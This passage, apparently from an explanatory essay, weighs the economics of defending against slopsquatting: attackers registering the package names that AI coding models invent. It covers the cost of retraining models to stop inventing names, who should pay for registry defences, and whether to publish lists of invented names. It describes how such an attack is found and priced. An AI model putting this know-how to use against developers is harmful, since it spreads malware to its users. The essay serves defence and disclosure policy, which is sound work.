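Using different models can do more to protect decisions. The fraud ring in the earlier refund example profits only if more than 53 percent of its false claims succeed. If one model accepts 90 percent of them and another accepts 10 percent, a shop that picks a model at random for each claim accepts 50 percent on average, and the ring loses money. Picking at random doesn't help if both models accept the same 90 percent.

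### When a less accurate model is worth having

Making a model harder to exploit can make it worse at ordinary work. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when:

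z = A × p

Suppose the normal model is 95 percent accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1 percent of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 percent accuracy across all inputs makes the same number of errors, so it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse than the normal model.

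Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one, and they advise most companies to look for simpler defences first. They also stress that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, which would change that advice.

Retraining the larger model in *LLM Ghostbusters* lowered its coding accuracy by 4.2 points. If a failed coding answer and an attack cost the same, the retraining would pay only if about 5.5 percent of requests led to an attack, which is implausible. But if a failed answer wastes $5 of a programmer's time and an attack costs $2,000, the threshold drops to about 0.014 percent, or one request in 7,000. The true threshold is higher in both cases, because the retrained model still invented some packages.

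### Why each party may leave it to another

A model developer pays for retraining and risks a lower score on the coding tests that customers compare, while its users would bear most of the losses from an attack. The developer also can't stop other companies' models from generating the same name, and it can reasonably point out that the registry distributes the malware.

The registry can answer that it did not invent the name. One reply in *Slopsquatting for the common good* puts the responsibility on the people who program with AI. Registries also have little money for extra work. PyPI has one full-time safety employee, helped by volunteers, for 8,000 to 24,000 new projects a month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Sonatype, which runs a registry for Java, complains in *Open Is Not Costless* that businesses treat public registries as part of their own systems and leave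 others to cover the costs.

Each user, finally, has too little at stake to do much alone, and may assume that somebody else will spot the malware.

The registry is nevertheless in the best position to act, because blocking a name protects the users of every model. In the earlier example, an attack through 100 names would do $24 million of damage. If a second safety employee cost $200,000 a year, the job would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of such an attack by about 0.8 percentage points. The registry would bear almost none of that damage, so AI companies and large employers have a reason to pay for the job.

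### Whether to publish the names

Researchers disagree about whether to publish the invented names they find. TrendAI put its full results online. Churilov now withholds any name that an outsider could register and shares the models' answers only with verified researchers.

A public list saves an attacker the cost of a search, which may be only $41 in model fees plus some labour. It saves a defender the same amount, which may matter more to a registry with one safety employee than to a criminal who expects to make thousands. The accidental publication of Churilov's list had no detectable effect on registrations, although the test could have missed a modest one.

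Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Churilov's count of shared names was too high for months, and outsiders with the full list might have noticed sooner.

An attacker can register a name in minutes, while a registry has to consider whether blocking it would harm anyone. So it makes sense to tell the registry first and publish each name once it is blocked and attackers can no longer use it. Churilov was able to tell PyPI first, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent him to a bounty programme that did not suit academic research.

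Researchers who report ordinary software flaws often set a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not anyone has fixed it. A deadline would put pressure on a slow registry here too, but any name still unblocked when the deadline passed would go to whoever registered it first.
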